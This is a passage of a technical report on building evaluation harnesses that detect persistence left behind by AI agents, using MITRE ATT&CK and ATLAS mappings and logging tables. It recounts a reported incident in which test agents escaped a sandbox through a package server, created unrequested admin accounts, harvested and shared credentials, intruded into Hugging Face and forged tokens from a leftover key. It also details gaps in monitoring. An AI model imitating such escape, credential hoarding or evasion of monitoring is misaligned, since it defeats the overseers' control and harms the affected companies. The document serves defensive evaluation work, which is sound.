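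The table would differ for other credentials. If the agent had created a personal access token in the developer's account, closing that account would normally disable the token. If the agent had added its public SSH key to the developer's account on a server, changing the password wouldn't remove the agent's access, because SSH key login doesn't use the password.

Whether the *agent* still has access depends on where it put the key. A later session of the agent can't use a key kept in a secret store that only the backup program can read, unless the agent also wrote the key into its notes. An agent could plausibly do this, since in the tests by Niu and colleagues, ordinary requests led agents to save passwords and keys in their notes. The cloud's list of accounts and keys would look the same either way, so a harness needs to check who can read the key as well as whether it exists.

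### New credentials and existing ones in ATT&CK

The backup example matches three entries in ATT&CK even though the developer made only one request. Creating the service account is Create Account (T1136), and adding its key and assigning its role are two forms of Account Manipulation (T1098).

| What the agent did | Closest ATT&CK entry |
| :- | :- |
| Created an account | Create Account (T1136); for a cloud account, T1136.003 |
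| Added a key to a cloud account | Additional Cloud Credentials (T1098.001) |
| Gave a cloud account another role | Additional Cloud Roles (T1098.003) |
| Added a public key to a server's list | SSH Authorized Keys (T1098.004) |
| Gave an account a role in a Kubernetes cluster | Additional Container Cluster Roles (T1098.006) |
| Connected an outside application to the company's services | Cloud Application Integration (T1671) |
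| Logged in with a credential that already existed | Valid Accounts (T1078) |

Create Account covers accounts on the system under attack, so it leaves out some accounts that agents open elsewhere. For example, The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent used a second account it controlled on a public site to vouch for its own code. Such an account can outlast the session without giving access to anything in the test environment.

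With a connected application, the lasting record is the user's authorization, and the application may hold many tokens under it. On GitHub, revoking one of those tokens leaves the authorization in place. An administrator has to revoke the authorization itself to end them all. (The application may also have created event subscriptions, as described earlier.)

Valid Accounts differs from the other rows because the agent creates nothing. A login adds an entry to the audit log, but the lists of accounts, keys and roles stay the same, so a snapshot comparison shows no difference. An administrator can delete an agent-created key without affecting anyone else, provided nothing has come to depend on it, but deleting an existing key means giving all its legitimate users a replacement.

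Issuing a new token from an old key is a borderline case, because the token is new but no account has gained a lasting credential. SecureLayer7's *GitHub App token abuse* links this practice to Steal Application Access Token (T1528), which ATT&CK has traditionally listed under Credential Access rather than Persistence. That classification makes more sense for a token that lasts an hour than for the private key used to issue it.

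### Credentials in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, required agents to find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents had no approved route to the internet, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, then searched outside services for material about their tasks.

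Hundreds of agents were involved, although many news reports refer to "the agent". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents could read one another's posts, so a credential found in one run became available in others.

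The agents had already created at least one account before the intrusion. On 26 June, they used a login that OpenAI had given to many test runs and a flaw in Artifactory to obtain administrator credentials. One agent then created a lasting local user. OpenAI's responders found that user on 5 July, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. This is a clear case of the Create Account technique, which nobody had asked the agents to use. The user probably outlasted the run that created it, since the evaluation consisted of many separate runs, but the report doesn't give that run's end time.

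The route into Hugging Face began with existing credentials. On 10 July, an agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed writing to the platform and posted them to the message board. Hugging Face's lists of accounts and keys would have looked the same before and after. The new record was the message on OpenAI's server, which fits this report's definition of a persistence mechanism because later runs could read it and log in.

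Inside Hugging Face, the agents mostly found more credentials. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) counts twelve main steps in the intrusion, based on Hugging Face's own account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In ten of them the agents read or used something that was already there, and in the other two they issued themselves tokens from what they had read. Delinea sells identity security, so its emphasis on credentials is unsurprising, but OpenAI's report also describes the agents repeatedly collecting and reusing them.

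Some Kubernetes tokens the agents issued to themselves expired after 24 hours, but a database password from the same intrusion had no expiry date. One stored object held 136 keys. A key for Hugging Face's private network let the agents enrol devices 181 times. On many private-network services, revoking a key doesn't remove devices that have already joined.

HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) examined files that the agents had left in two public repositories. The files included a cloud credential issued at 18:01 on 11 July and valid until 00:13 the next morning. During part of that time, any visitor to the repository could have copied and used it. A database credential left beside it would stay valid until someone replaced it.

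### Four outside accounts and a GitHub token

Secondary reports make two more specific claims about credentials. The first is a count of four, described as accounts in some versions and services in others. Rescana's *OpenAI autonomous agent exploits Hugging Face data pipeline* refers in its full title to credentials exposed across four services.

OpenAI's technical report describes the outside access differently. It lists the 14 Hugging Face credentials and one user's account at an artifact-storage service that it calls Organization 1. The agents also took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. The application required no login, and the agents then used it to query other services with exposed credentials. These details don't confirm a count of four accounts, but they don't rule it out, because several credentials can belong to one person.

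The second claim has better support. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) says that at 23:08 UTC on 12 July, an agent issued itself an installation token for a GitHub integration that allowed it to write to repositories and pull requests. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports the same permissions and attributes them to a compromised GitHub App. HiddenLayer separately recovered a configuration file showing how Hugging Face's automation issued tokens for its source code and what permissions they carried.

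OpenAI does not describe the token, but it confirms that on 13 July the agents used a recovered authentication key to modify a private repository, open a draft pull request and start the repository's automatic build. A token issued at 23:08 would have expired at 00:08, so the agents must have used it before then or issued another. The one-hour limit would not have stopped them from issuing more tokens while they still controlled whatever issued them.

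According to noze, Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, whereas OpenAI later reported that the agents had modified a repository on a branch that was then deleted. Both could be true if Hugging Face was describing what remained after the deletion. OpenAI says the change was never merged or released.

### What outlived the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says the company removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

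Copies of credentials can remain after the credentials stop working. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. A harness that only searches for leftover keys would count those two as access, so it also needs to test whether each key still works.

On OpenAI's own systems, a signing key that agents obtained during an intrusion still worked after the intrusion ended. On 13 July, agents obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens. They left the encrypted key, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found this material and used it to create a new administrator token, which Artifactory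 accepted.

These agents ran on a different internal model from the one used in the intrusion. No job had restarted them, and they did not need any memory of the earlier run. They found the material while working on their own task, six days after other agents had obtained the key. OpenAI notes that they did not need to maintain an implant in the server, because they could create new administrator credentials at any time.

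This is strong evidence that one run's credentials can give access to another, but weaker evidence that agents plan for their successors. Agents used the cache to exchange notes and tools during the incident, so the material may have been there for immediate use. Access also depended on the server still trusting the old signing key. The leftover files would have been useless if OpenAI had replaced that key.

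ATT&CK covers this under Forge Web Credentials (T1606), another entry it has traditionally listed under obtaining credentials. A harness that checked only for techniques labelled Persistence could therefore have missed the incident's clearest example of lasting access.

Agents can also return without a leftover credential. After the cleanup on 5 July, the agents were back on the internet within three days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they got back online by making the rebuilt server send requests for them, and that they rebuilt the message board with requests that needed no login. Revoking the old credentials had not removed the weaknesses that let the agents back in.

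### Accounts that nobody owns

On 20 July, responders at OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. No employee had requested the accounts, so nobody could say what they were for or notice that they were no longer needed. They are an example of a wider problem with machine identities. A company normally disables a person's account when that person leaves, but nothing similar happens when an agent's session ends.

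tommeier lists independence from any one person as an advantage of GitHub Apps, and for reliability it is. A nightly build shouldn't fail because the employee who set it up has resigned. But the same independence means that no resignation will prompt anyone to remove the app.

Shared credentials make it harder to work out afterwards who used them. OpenAI had given many test runs the same Artifactory login, and Hugging Face had used one powerful credential across several Kubernetes clusters. According to Delinea's analysis, investigators can't tell from a credential shared this way which cluster used it. OpenAI removed its shared login from new test runs on 5 and 6 July, after the first compromise.

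SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also finds that the intrusion spread through machine identities. It recommends minimal permissions, short-lived credentials and monitoring of service accounts for unusual behavior. Short lifetimes would limit the damage from an abandoned token, but an agent with permission to create accounts can create one with a key that never expires, as in the backup example.

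The 22 accounts came from a research environment with reduced safeguards and models trained to be unusually persistent, so they are poor evidence of how many ownerless accounts agents leave behind in ordinary companies. Estimating that number would require organisations to record whether an agent created each service account and which person is now responsible for it. The "created by" field is often not enough, because it may name an agent that no longer exists.

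## Where do attacker catalogues fit agents, and where do they fail?

MITRE's two catalogues cover some of the mechanisms described so far better than others. In the table below, a close match means an entry describes both the record and how it takes effect. A loose match means the entry describes only part of this or was written for another kind of system. The ratings don't depend on who made the change or why. Numbers beginning with AML are from ATLAS.

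| Mechanism | Effect | Closest entry | Match |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| cron job, systemd timer or Windows task | Restarts | T1053 | Close |
| Service, autostart entry or initialization script | Restarts | T1543, T1547 or T1037 | Close |
| Shell startup file, WMI subscription, udev rule or cloud function | Restarts | T1546 | Close |
| Scheduled prompt in a vendor's account | Restarts and instructs | T1053 | Loose |
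| Repository webhook | Restarts, or keeps access | T1546 | Loose |
| Startup hook in a scaffold | Restarts | T1546 or AML.T0081 | Loose |
| Saved memory | Instructs | AML.T0080.000 | Close |
| Default prompt or instruction file | Instructs | AML.T0081 | Close |
| Skill or tool description | Instructs | AML.T0110 | Close |
| Permission setting | Keeps access | AML.T0081 | Close |
| New account | Keeps access | T1136 | Close |
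| New key or role | Keeps access | T1098 | Close |
| Connected application | Keeps access | T1671 | Close |
| Existing credential copied to where later runs can read it | Keeps access | T1078 | Loose |
| Request left for another agent | Instructs | AML.T0093 or AML.T0099 | Loose |
| Request left for a person | Restarts, if the person agrees | No Persistence entry | None |

Most of the close matches are in operating systems and accounts, which intruders have used for decades, or in the agent files that ATLAS began to cover in 2025. The fit would look worse if the table also rated how well each entry describes whoever made the change.

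### An intruder's methods, used with permission

ATT&CK's entries describe what intruders do. MITRE describes Account Manipulation as preserving access to "a compromised account", and Create Account as maintaining access to "victim systems". An agent often doesn't need to compromise anything. In the backup example, the agent used its own identity to do what the developer had asked, and its work still matched three entries.

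This problem is older than agents. Beckwith (2026) points out in *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary* that individual ATT&CK techniques also occur in legitimate administration and need interpretation. But a human intruder lacks permission, whereas an agent may use the same account to make a requested change and an unrequested one within a minute of each other.

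This limits how much of an existing detection rule a harness can reuse. In MITRE's Windows analytic for scheduled tasks, the part that detects a new task works just as well for agents. But the check for unexpected authors can miss tasks created by an agent running under a developer's account, because that author is expected. It can also flag tasks created by an agent with its own new service account, even when the agent did exactly what it was told.

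### A foothold made of text

ATT&CK's Persistence tactic covers footholds on systems, but an agent can influence later sessions through one sentence in a memory file, without changing the system's programs, schedules or accounts. ATT&CK was not designed for this case, which ATLAS partly covers.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) mostly treats the agent as the victim. It defines Persistence as keeping a foothold "via AI artifacts or software", and gives poisoned training data and manipulated models as typical examples. In its Context Poisoning technique, an outsider plants instructions in an agent's memory. If an agent wrote the same instructions for its successors on its own initiative, the file would be identical but there would be no outsider. A harness can still label the record with the ATLAS number, as long as its report identifies the agent as the author.

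One ATLAS entry, Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103), comes closer to treating the agent as an actor. It covers attackers who launch an agent in a victim's environment, and MITRE notes that an attacker who lets the agent make its own decisions also gives up control. But the entry falls under the Execution tactic and does not cover what the agent might leave behind.

### Requests that somebody else carries out

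Suppose a coding agent runs out of time while moving a database. It opens a ticket asking to be run again on Monday with the same access. If a second agent processes tickets every night, that agent may start the run. Otherwise a person may read the ticket on Monday and start it. The coding agent has created no schedule or key, and the ticket is the only new record.

The closest entry is Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093). MITRE lists ticketing systems and email among the routes, and includes cases where a rule makes an agent act on incoming text. AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) covers text planted in a database or document store that an agent's tools search. Both entries match only loosely, because they describe an attacker planting malicious or misleading content, while the coding agent wrote an honest request from its normal account.

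A request to a person fits even less well. ATT&CK has an entry called User Execution, traditionally under the Execution tactic, for attackers who get people to run something harmful. That label would be odd for a developer who reads an open request, agrees with it and presses a button. The developer's decision is arguably a safeguard, and many teams would want agents to ask this way. But the agent may come back with the same access, and a harness won't find the reason in the list of jobs or keys.

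Requests between agents can also outlast the record that started them. For example, suppose each request from a coding or review agent leads, on average, to 0.5 further requests from the same type of agent and 0.6 from the other type. Within either group alone, the requests would die out, because each leads to fewer than one more. Across both groups, each request leads to 1.1 more on average, so the number grows by an average of 10% per round.

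The general version puts these averages in a matrix $B$, whose spectral radius $\rho(B)$ is the long-run growth factor per round. Matsuoka gives an example, with invented numbers, of a malicious instruction spreading between two groups of agents. Each group's own average is below 1, but $\rho(B) = 1.092$. Isolating the agents and restricting what they can store reduces $\rho(B)$ to 0.381. The example shows why a harness that tests each agent separately could conclude that a leftover request is harmless when the composition would keep repeating it. ATLAS has an entry for prompts that copy themselves (AML.T0061), but it labels a single prompt, while the growth factor is a property of the whole composition.

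### What version 20 added, and what ATLAS still lacks

In its notes for ATT&CK version 20, MITRE announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques in Enterprise" and mentions a new campaign entry about an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. MITRE's summary gives the tactics of the new techniques for industrial control systems (execution, and command and control). It gives neither names nor tactics for the Enterprise AI techniques, so readers can't tell from it whether any of them falls under Persistence. A harness's developers should check the machine-readable changelog that MITRE publishes with each release before they rely on version 20.

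The security company SCYTHE names two of the AI techniques from version 19 of ATT&CK, Generate Content and Query Public AI Services. Judging by their names, both cover people using AI as a tool for an attack, and neither would leave anything running on the victim's systems. ATT&CK covers only observed attacks, so an agent that leaves itself a way back during an evaluation might not count, at least until something similar happens in a real intrusion.

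MITRE also revised 33 Enterprise data components in version 20, including Process Creation, File Modification and Application Log Content. None is specifically about prompts, agent memory or tool descriptions. Even if one of the new techniques concerns an agent's memory, defenders would probably have to detect it through a general event, such as a changed file, and then work out separately that an agent reads that file.

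ATLAS can react sooner because it accepts techniques that have worked only in research, such as Tool Data Poisoning, which is still at the lowest maturity level. The catalogue is also growing quickly. According to MITRE, it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies had contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques by May 2026, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases.

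At least nine ATLAS techniques fall under Persistence in version 2026.07. Besides the entries already mentioned, they include manipulated models and poisoned training data. None of the nine is about creating a schedule, a webhook, a key or an account. Some related entries exist, but MITRE lists them under other tactics:

| ATLAS entry | Tactic | What it covers | Related change that it leaves out |
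| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Activation Triggers (AML.T0084.002) | Discovery | Finding out which emails, documents or messages start an agent | Creating a new trigger |
| Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094) | Defense Evasion | Text telling a model to act at a later keyword or request | Leaving such text for a later session |
| Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103) | Execution | Launching an agent | Arranging for an agent to start again |
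| Establish Accounts (AML.T0021) | Resource Development | Opening accounts in preparation for an attack | Creating an account in order to return |

Using both catalogues closes some of these gaps, since ATT&CK covers ordinary schedules and new accounts. The combination doesn't help much with a scheduled prompt in a vendor's account or a request in a ticket. ATT&CK is much more detailed about older tools. Glexia's *Enterprise sub-techniques*, a copy of MITRE's list, has a separate entry for At, a scheduling utility that Windows has deprecated, but a prompt that a vendor's servers run every morning falls under the general entry for scheduled jobs.

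### Three other groupings

Other researchers have sorted persistence in ways that owe less to ATT&CK's tactics. Three of these groupings are worth comparing on the same mechanisms.

Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, examined 12 open-source agents that search other systems for security weaknesses. In their attacks, an attacker who controlled the target system took over the agent examining it. They labelled persistence "hard" for ten of the agents and "soft" for one, Artemis, and found no reliable way to persist in the last, STRIX. They assumed that operators reset the container where the agent runs its tools after every job, so they didn't count a foothold there as persistence. To return after a reset, an attacker typically had to alter the application's own code or related resources.

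The two labels suggest that a hard mechanism restores the attacker's control whatever the model does, while a soft one depends on the model following stored text, though the paper may draw the boundary somewhat differently. On this reading, the distinction is useful for planning tests, because one successful run is good evidence that a hard mechanism works, but testing a soft one may take many follow-up sessions.

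CyberPersistBench sorts its tasks into seven categories (auth, service, trigger, autoload, application, control and flow). Chen and colleagues chose mechanisms that are native to the host system and whose survival a program can check, by testing whether something runs again or whether the agent can log in again. These checks correspond to restarting and keeping access. No check corresponds to instructing a later run, which makes sense for a benchmark of host intrusions but leaves out much of what is new about agents.

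Matsuoka asks what durable state someone would have to rebuild after a compromise. The analysis treats the probability of an agent's next action $a$ as

$$p_\theta(a \mid x, e, m, h)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ the current input, $e$ the environment, $m$ the memory or configuration, and $h$ the state of the scaffold. A hidden instruction could be in any of the lasting parts. Possible carriers include memory, document stores, records of earlier tasks, startup and identity files, tool descriptions, skills, plugins and event hooks. Replacing the model would not remove a malicious skill, and deleting the email that activated an instruction would not remove the instruction from memory.

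A black-box harness can take snapshots of $e$, $m$ and $h$, but not of the weights $\theta$. Matsuoka warns that a backdoor in the weights and an instruction in a memory file can produce the same sequence of tool calls. If the snapshots show no difference and a later session still behaves strangely, the weights may be the cause.

Here is how the groupings treat six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Effect | Hard or soft | Category in Chen and colleagues | Carrier in Matsuoka |
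| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| crontab line | Restarts | Hard | Trigger | Not listed |
| Repository webhook | Restarts | Hard, if the receiver runs code | None | Not listed |
| Startup hook in a scaffold | Restarts | Hard | No clear place | Event hook |
| Saved memory | Instructs | Soft | No clear place | Memory |
| Key for logging in to a server | Keeps access | Unclear | Auth | None; counts as authority |
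| Ticket asking for another run | Instructs, if an agent reads it | Soft | No clear place | Only if a document store includes it |

A harness designer mainly needs to know where to look after a session and what to try next. Matsuoka's list is the best of the three for deciding where to look, because a harness can copy each carrier before and after a session. The list needs additions for schedules, outside subscriptions and credentials, and CyberPersistBench's categories supply many of those for a single machine. For deciding what to try next, the three effects used in this report seem more useful than any of the published groupings. If a change restarts something, the harness can set off the trigger and watch for a new process. If it instructs an agent, the harness can start another session and examine that session's input and actions. If it keeps access, the harness can try the credential.

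Sorting by effect has weaknesses too. It doesn't list places to search, so a designer may overlook mailboxes. It also groups a crontab line with a webhook, even though finding them requires access to different companies' records. The hard and soft labels work best as a second column beside the effect, used to decide how many times to repeat the test.

### Reasons to keep the ATT&CK labels

The strongest reason to use an attacker catalogue is probably its shared vocabulary. A security team that reads "T1136", ATT&CK's label for creating an account, in an evaluation report can look up what the technique involves and which of the team's own rules should detect it. Without the label, each evaluator would describe the same new account differently, and results would be harder to compare. CyberPersistBench also maps its categories to ATT&CK, so evaluators whose harness records the labels can compare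 their findings with the benchmark's.

The existing detection rules also save work, at least for the events they cover, because a new scheduled task appears in the same Windows log whether a person or an agent created it.

ATT&CK's list also helps designers catch omissions. A designer who starts from what agents usually do will think of memory files and schedules, but might overlook Additional Email Delegate Permissions (T1098.002). An agent that manages someone's inbox could give another account standing access to it without changing any schedule, memory file or API key. Device Registration (T1098.005), which covers adding a device to an account, is also easy to miss. The agents did something similar when they enrolled devices in Hugging Face's private network, although MITRE's entry is about login and device-management systems. The list also includes screensavers and print processors, which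 an agent is unlikely to choose, but a designer who sees them there can exclude them deliberately.

### Reasons to be wary of them

The word "Persistence" implies an attacker's aim. A report that an agent "used three persistence techniques" sounds alarming, but it could technically describe a nightly backup. Pasquini and colleagues offer a partial defence of adversarial language, arguing that a hallucination or planning error can lead to the same unsafe action an attacker would try to cause, so designers should treat the attacker as the worst case. This is a good argument for designing defences around an attacker, but it is less convincing for measurement, because evaluators often want to know how many agents did something unasked.

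A catalogue can also give testers false confidence. The part of OpenClaw's threat model organised by ATLAS tactics lists three threats under Persistence: installing a malicious skill, poisoning a skill's update and tampering with the agent's configuration. OpenClaw also has saved memory and its own scheduler, but neither is listed there, though other parts of the threat model may cover them. Someone who checked only the Persistence entries could test all three threats and never look in the database of scheduled jobs.

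The number of techniques an attacker uses is also a poor measure of danger. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses ATT&CK to classify the activity of people who misused Anthropic's models. The analysis covered 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). The least skilled users averaged about 16 distinct techniques, and the most skilled about 20. The riskier users often differed from the others in the stage of the attack at which they used AI. Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes AI-enabled attackers dangerous, partly because AI can link many steps together.

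The averages come from human users whom Anthropic had already banned, so they are weak evidence about agents working on ordinary tasks. But the problem with counting probably applies to agents too. An agent that sets up a backup can match three entries, while one that leaves a working administrator key in a shared file may match only one, and loosely. A harness that adds a catalogue label to its record of a change should also rate how well the entry matches. It must allow "none" as a label, or evaluators will label a request made in a ticket as whichever technique sounds nearest.

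## What must the harness log for each mechanism?

A harness can only label changes that it has recorded. Most of the changes described so far leave a trace when an agent makes them, but the traces are spread across the test machine, the scaffold, and accounts at outside companies, and some last only minutes. Before the session starts, the harness developer therefore has to choose which events to collect.

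For each mechanism, the harness should record the change, its first use and any deletion. The three effects determine what to look for after the change: a restarted program, text loaded into a model's input, or a login.

### The events to record

The last column of this table gives the nearest ATT&CK data component.

| Mechanism | Event to record | Where it appears | ATT&CK data component |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
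| cron job, systemd timer or Windows task | New, changed or deleted job | Operating system | Scheduled Job Creation or Modification |
| Kubernetes CronJob | Request to create, change or delete it | Kubernetes API server | Scheduled Job Creation or Modification |
| Service | New, changed or deleted definition | Operating system | Service Creation or Modification |
| Startup entry, startup script, shell file or udev rule | New or changed file or registry key | Operating system | File Creation or Modification; Windows Registry Key Creation or Modification |
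| WMI subscription | New filter, consumer or link between them | Windows | WMI Creation |
| Cloud function or event rule | New or changed function or rule | Cloud provider's audit log | Cloud Service Modification |
| Scheduled prompt in a vendor's account | New, changed or paused task | Vendor's task list or audit log | None in practice |
| Webhook or mailbox subscription | Registration, renewal, change or deletion | Service's audit log or subscription list | Application Log Content |
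| Startup hook, permission setting or instruction file | Old and new text | Operating system | File Modification |
| Default prompt | Old and new text | Operating system or vendor's console | File Modification if it is a file; otherwise none |
| Saved memory | Write, change or deletion of an entry | Scaffold or memory store | File Modification if it is a file; otherwise none |
| Skill or tool description | Changed text, code or linked page | Scaffold, tool server or web page | File Modification for installed files; otherwise none |
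| Request to another agent or a person | The message or ticket | Messaging or ticket service | Application Log Content, if the service keeps a log |
| New account | Creation of the account | Identity system | User Account Creation |
| New role or group membership | The grant | Identity system | User Account Modification; Group Modification |
| API key or token | Issue of the key, with its expiry date | Issuing service | Web Credential Creation or User Account Modification |
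| SSH key | New public key in a server's list | Operating system | File Modification |
| Connected application | The user's consent | Provider's audit log | Application Log Content |
| Existing credential | A login, or a copy left where later runs can read it | Login records; for a copy, wherever the agent wrote it | User Account Authentication or Web Credential Usage; none for the copy |

MITRE also has components for most first uses. Process Creation covers the program a job starts, and the two login components in the last row cover the first use of a new key. File Access is the nearest match when a scaffold loads a memory file, but it is weaker evidence because the scaffold may pass only part of the file to the model.

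The labels are less reliable for deletions. MITRE has components for deleting files, registry keys and accounts, but not for deleting a scheduled job or a service. Windows writes event 4699 when someone deletes a task, and MITRE lists that event under Scheduled Job *Creation*. If a harness counted every event under that label as a new job, it would count a job twice when an agent created and then deleted it.

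The event logged when a scheduled job is created may not include what the job does. MITRE ATT&CK puts the job's name, timing and commands in a separate component, *Scheduled Job Metadata* (2021). The harness needs those details to identify the trigger and to judge whether the job would start an agent or only a script.

The label Application Log Content, by contrast, is too broad, since it covers almost any record an application keeps of its own activity. It would apply to both a new webhook and a ticket asking for another run, so the harness should also save the service's own name for the event.

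A scheduled prompt in a vendor's account is a borderline case. It fits MITRE's definition of Scheduled Job Creation, but none of the log sources MITRE lists there would record a task stored in a claude.ai account.

### Events the harness has to define

For the rows marked "none", general events such as File Modification help only when the text is in a file. When a memory is in a database or a vendor's account, a defender may have no standard event at all. The harness needs at least four events of its own:

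| Event | What it contains | Where to capture it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Memory write | Store, entry, text before and after, the agent that wrote it, and the outside content it had read in that session | The memory tool, plus a comparison of the store |
| Context load | Session, file or entry, and the text that reached the model | Between the scaffold and the model |
| Tool or skill change | Description, code and linked pages, before and after | Copies from before and after the session |
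| Delegation | Sender, recipient, full request, and the earlier request that led to it | The channel between the agents |

Agents often save summaries, so an evaluator who finds a strange note needs a log of what the agent had read to trace the note to its source, such as an email. The harness should also compare snapshots of the memory store to catch entries that a program added without using the memory tool.

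A relay can capture context loads. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of unsafe behaviour by workplace agents, sent all calls to remote models through a relay on the evaluators' own machine. Such a relay could copy every request. Scaffolds normally send the full conversation each time, so the copies would include any memory or default prompt the scaffold had loaded, even if its own log omitted it. They would not include text that the vendor adds on its servers, such as an earlier conversation stored there.

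A harness can use existing names to log memory writes. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, now includes memory operations in its conventions for generative AI. Latitude's *Memory*, the documentation for a monitoring product that uses these conventions, lists seven operations, including creating, updating, deleting and searching for entries. A delete operation without an entry's identifier wipes the whole store, so one log line may record the loss of hundreds of notes. If the developer doesn't include the entry's text, Latitude can show that a change happened but not what it was.

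### Four sources of evidence

The harness can learn about these events from the agent's tool calls, the operating system, the audit logs of outside services, and snapshot comparison.

| Source | What it shows well | What it misses |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Tool calls | What the agent asked for, in its own words | What a script, package or remote tool did after the call |
| Operating-system events | Which process changed a file or started a program, and under which account | Changes at outside services; often the text that changed |
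| Outside audit logs | New keys, roles and webhooks, and the account responsible | Events the service doesn't log or doesn't show customers; which agent was using a shared account |
| Snapshot comparison | Every remaining difference in the places it covers | Who made the change and why; anything created and removed between two snapshots |

**Tool calls** are the easiest to collect because they already pass through the scaffold. But a call may contain only "run the setup script", whether the script creates a scheduled job, installs a package or edits a startup file. Saving a copy of the script helps, unless it downloads further instructions. Remote tools are even harder to log. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that tools may act outside the part of the system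 that operators monitor.

Operating-system events fill much of this gap on the test machine. The harness can use them to trace a new crontab line to the script that wrote it, and that script to the tool call that started it. But an encrypted request to another company normally appears only as a network connection, so a request that creates a permanent administrator key could look much like a harmless one, such as a weather lookup.

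An outside service's audit log can identify the key, but often under a shared or borrowed name, as with the GitHub commits that appear under a developer's account. The harness can avoid some of this uncertainty by running the services itself. Zhou and colleagues did this for the web pages, mail, messaging and other services their tasks needed, and recorded the requests and their effects. But their containers could still reach the public internet, so if an agent had registered a webhook at a real company, the controlled services would not have recorded it.

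**Snapshots** find changes that nobody predicted, but timing limits them. Suppose a temporary job exists for $d$ minutes and the harness takes a snapshot every $T$ minutes. If the two timings are unrelated and $d < T$, the probability that a snapshot catches the job is

$$P = \frac{d}{T}$$

Hourly snapshots have about a 3% chance of catching a job that exists for two minutes. Snapshots taken only before and after the session have no chance of catching a job that the agent creates and deletes during it. A deleted job may still have made a lasting change. For example, if the job created a key before the agent deleted the job, the final snapshot would contain a key with no apparent origin.

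AgentS4D suggests how much an evaluator could miss by checking only the finished work. It ran 20 combinations of scaffold and model on 328 tasks containing a planted harmful instruction, 6,560 runs in all. Of the 4,461 runs the benchmark judged unsafe, 818 (18%) had no evidence of unsafe behavior in what the agent delivered, and 810 of those still completed the task. In 649 of the 810, the evidence came from tool use, outside services or changes to stored state. These figures are approximate because nobody had checked by hand whether the evidence was assigned to the right stages.

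Zhou and colleagues could not reach a verdict in 128 of the benchmark's runs, 97 of them because the agent's files failed to export. They count a run as unsafe if there is clear evidence of unsafe behaviour, even when other records are lost, but count it as safe only if the records needed to judge it are available. This rule suits persistence too. One log row is enough to establish that an agent left a scheduled job, but concluding that it left nothing requires working records from every place the harness claims to cover.

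### The minimum record

Several sources may describe the same change, so the harness should merge them into one record and keep links to the originals. The record needs at least these fields:

| Field | What to enter | Why it matters |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Time | When the change happened and when the harness learned of it | Services' clocks differ, and audit logs can arrive late |
| Acting agent | The particular agent and run | Several copies of one agent may be working at once |
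| Delegating agent or user | Who asked the acting agent, with a link to that request | The acting agent may never have seen the user's words |
| Object | The exact job, file, entry, account or key, and the system that holds it | Someone may need to test or remove it |
| Old and new value | Text or settings before and after | An edit can matter more than a new object |
| Identity used | The account or credential behind the change | It may belong to a person or to several agents |
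| Trigger | The time, event or reading that makes it take effect | A later test has to reproduce it |
| Expiry | A date, "none" or "unknown" | A temporary request can leave a permanent change |
| Authorising instruction | The exact words and who wrote them, or "none found" | A later reader can check the wording |

The log needs separate values for "none" and "unknown" because a key with an unknown expiry date might stop working tonight. In the last field, "none found" means only that the harness searched the saved requests and found no permission. A manager could still have given permission by phone.

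Logging old and new values is risky when they are secrets, because anyone who can read the log could steal the keys in it. For a long random key, the harness can store the service's identifier and a digest, which let an evaluator recognise the key later but not use it. A plain digest is less safe for a short password, because someone could guess passwords until one matched. If the test environment uses only fake credentials, as in AgentS4D, storing them in full does little harm.

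The catalogue label and its match rating can wait until after the session, whereas a lost old value may be impossible to recover.

### Why a composition needs the whole chain of requests

With one agent and one user, the instruction that authorised a change is usually easy to find. When several agents work together, a user may ask one agent for something, and that agent may ask a second to make the change. If the harness logs only the second agent and the instruction it received, the record omits what the user wanted.

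Let $G_i$ be the set of actions that request $i$ in the chain permits, and $e_i$ the time when that permission ends. If nobody can pass on more authority than they received, the last agent may do only what is in

$$G_1 \cap G_2 \cap \dots \cap G_n$$

and only until the earliest of $e_1, \dots, e_n$. A harness can't work out either limit from the last request alone. Many real systems don't enforce the limits, which is a further reason to record the chain.

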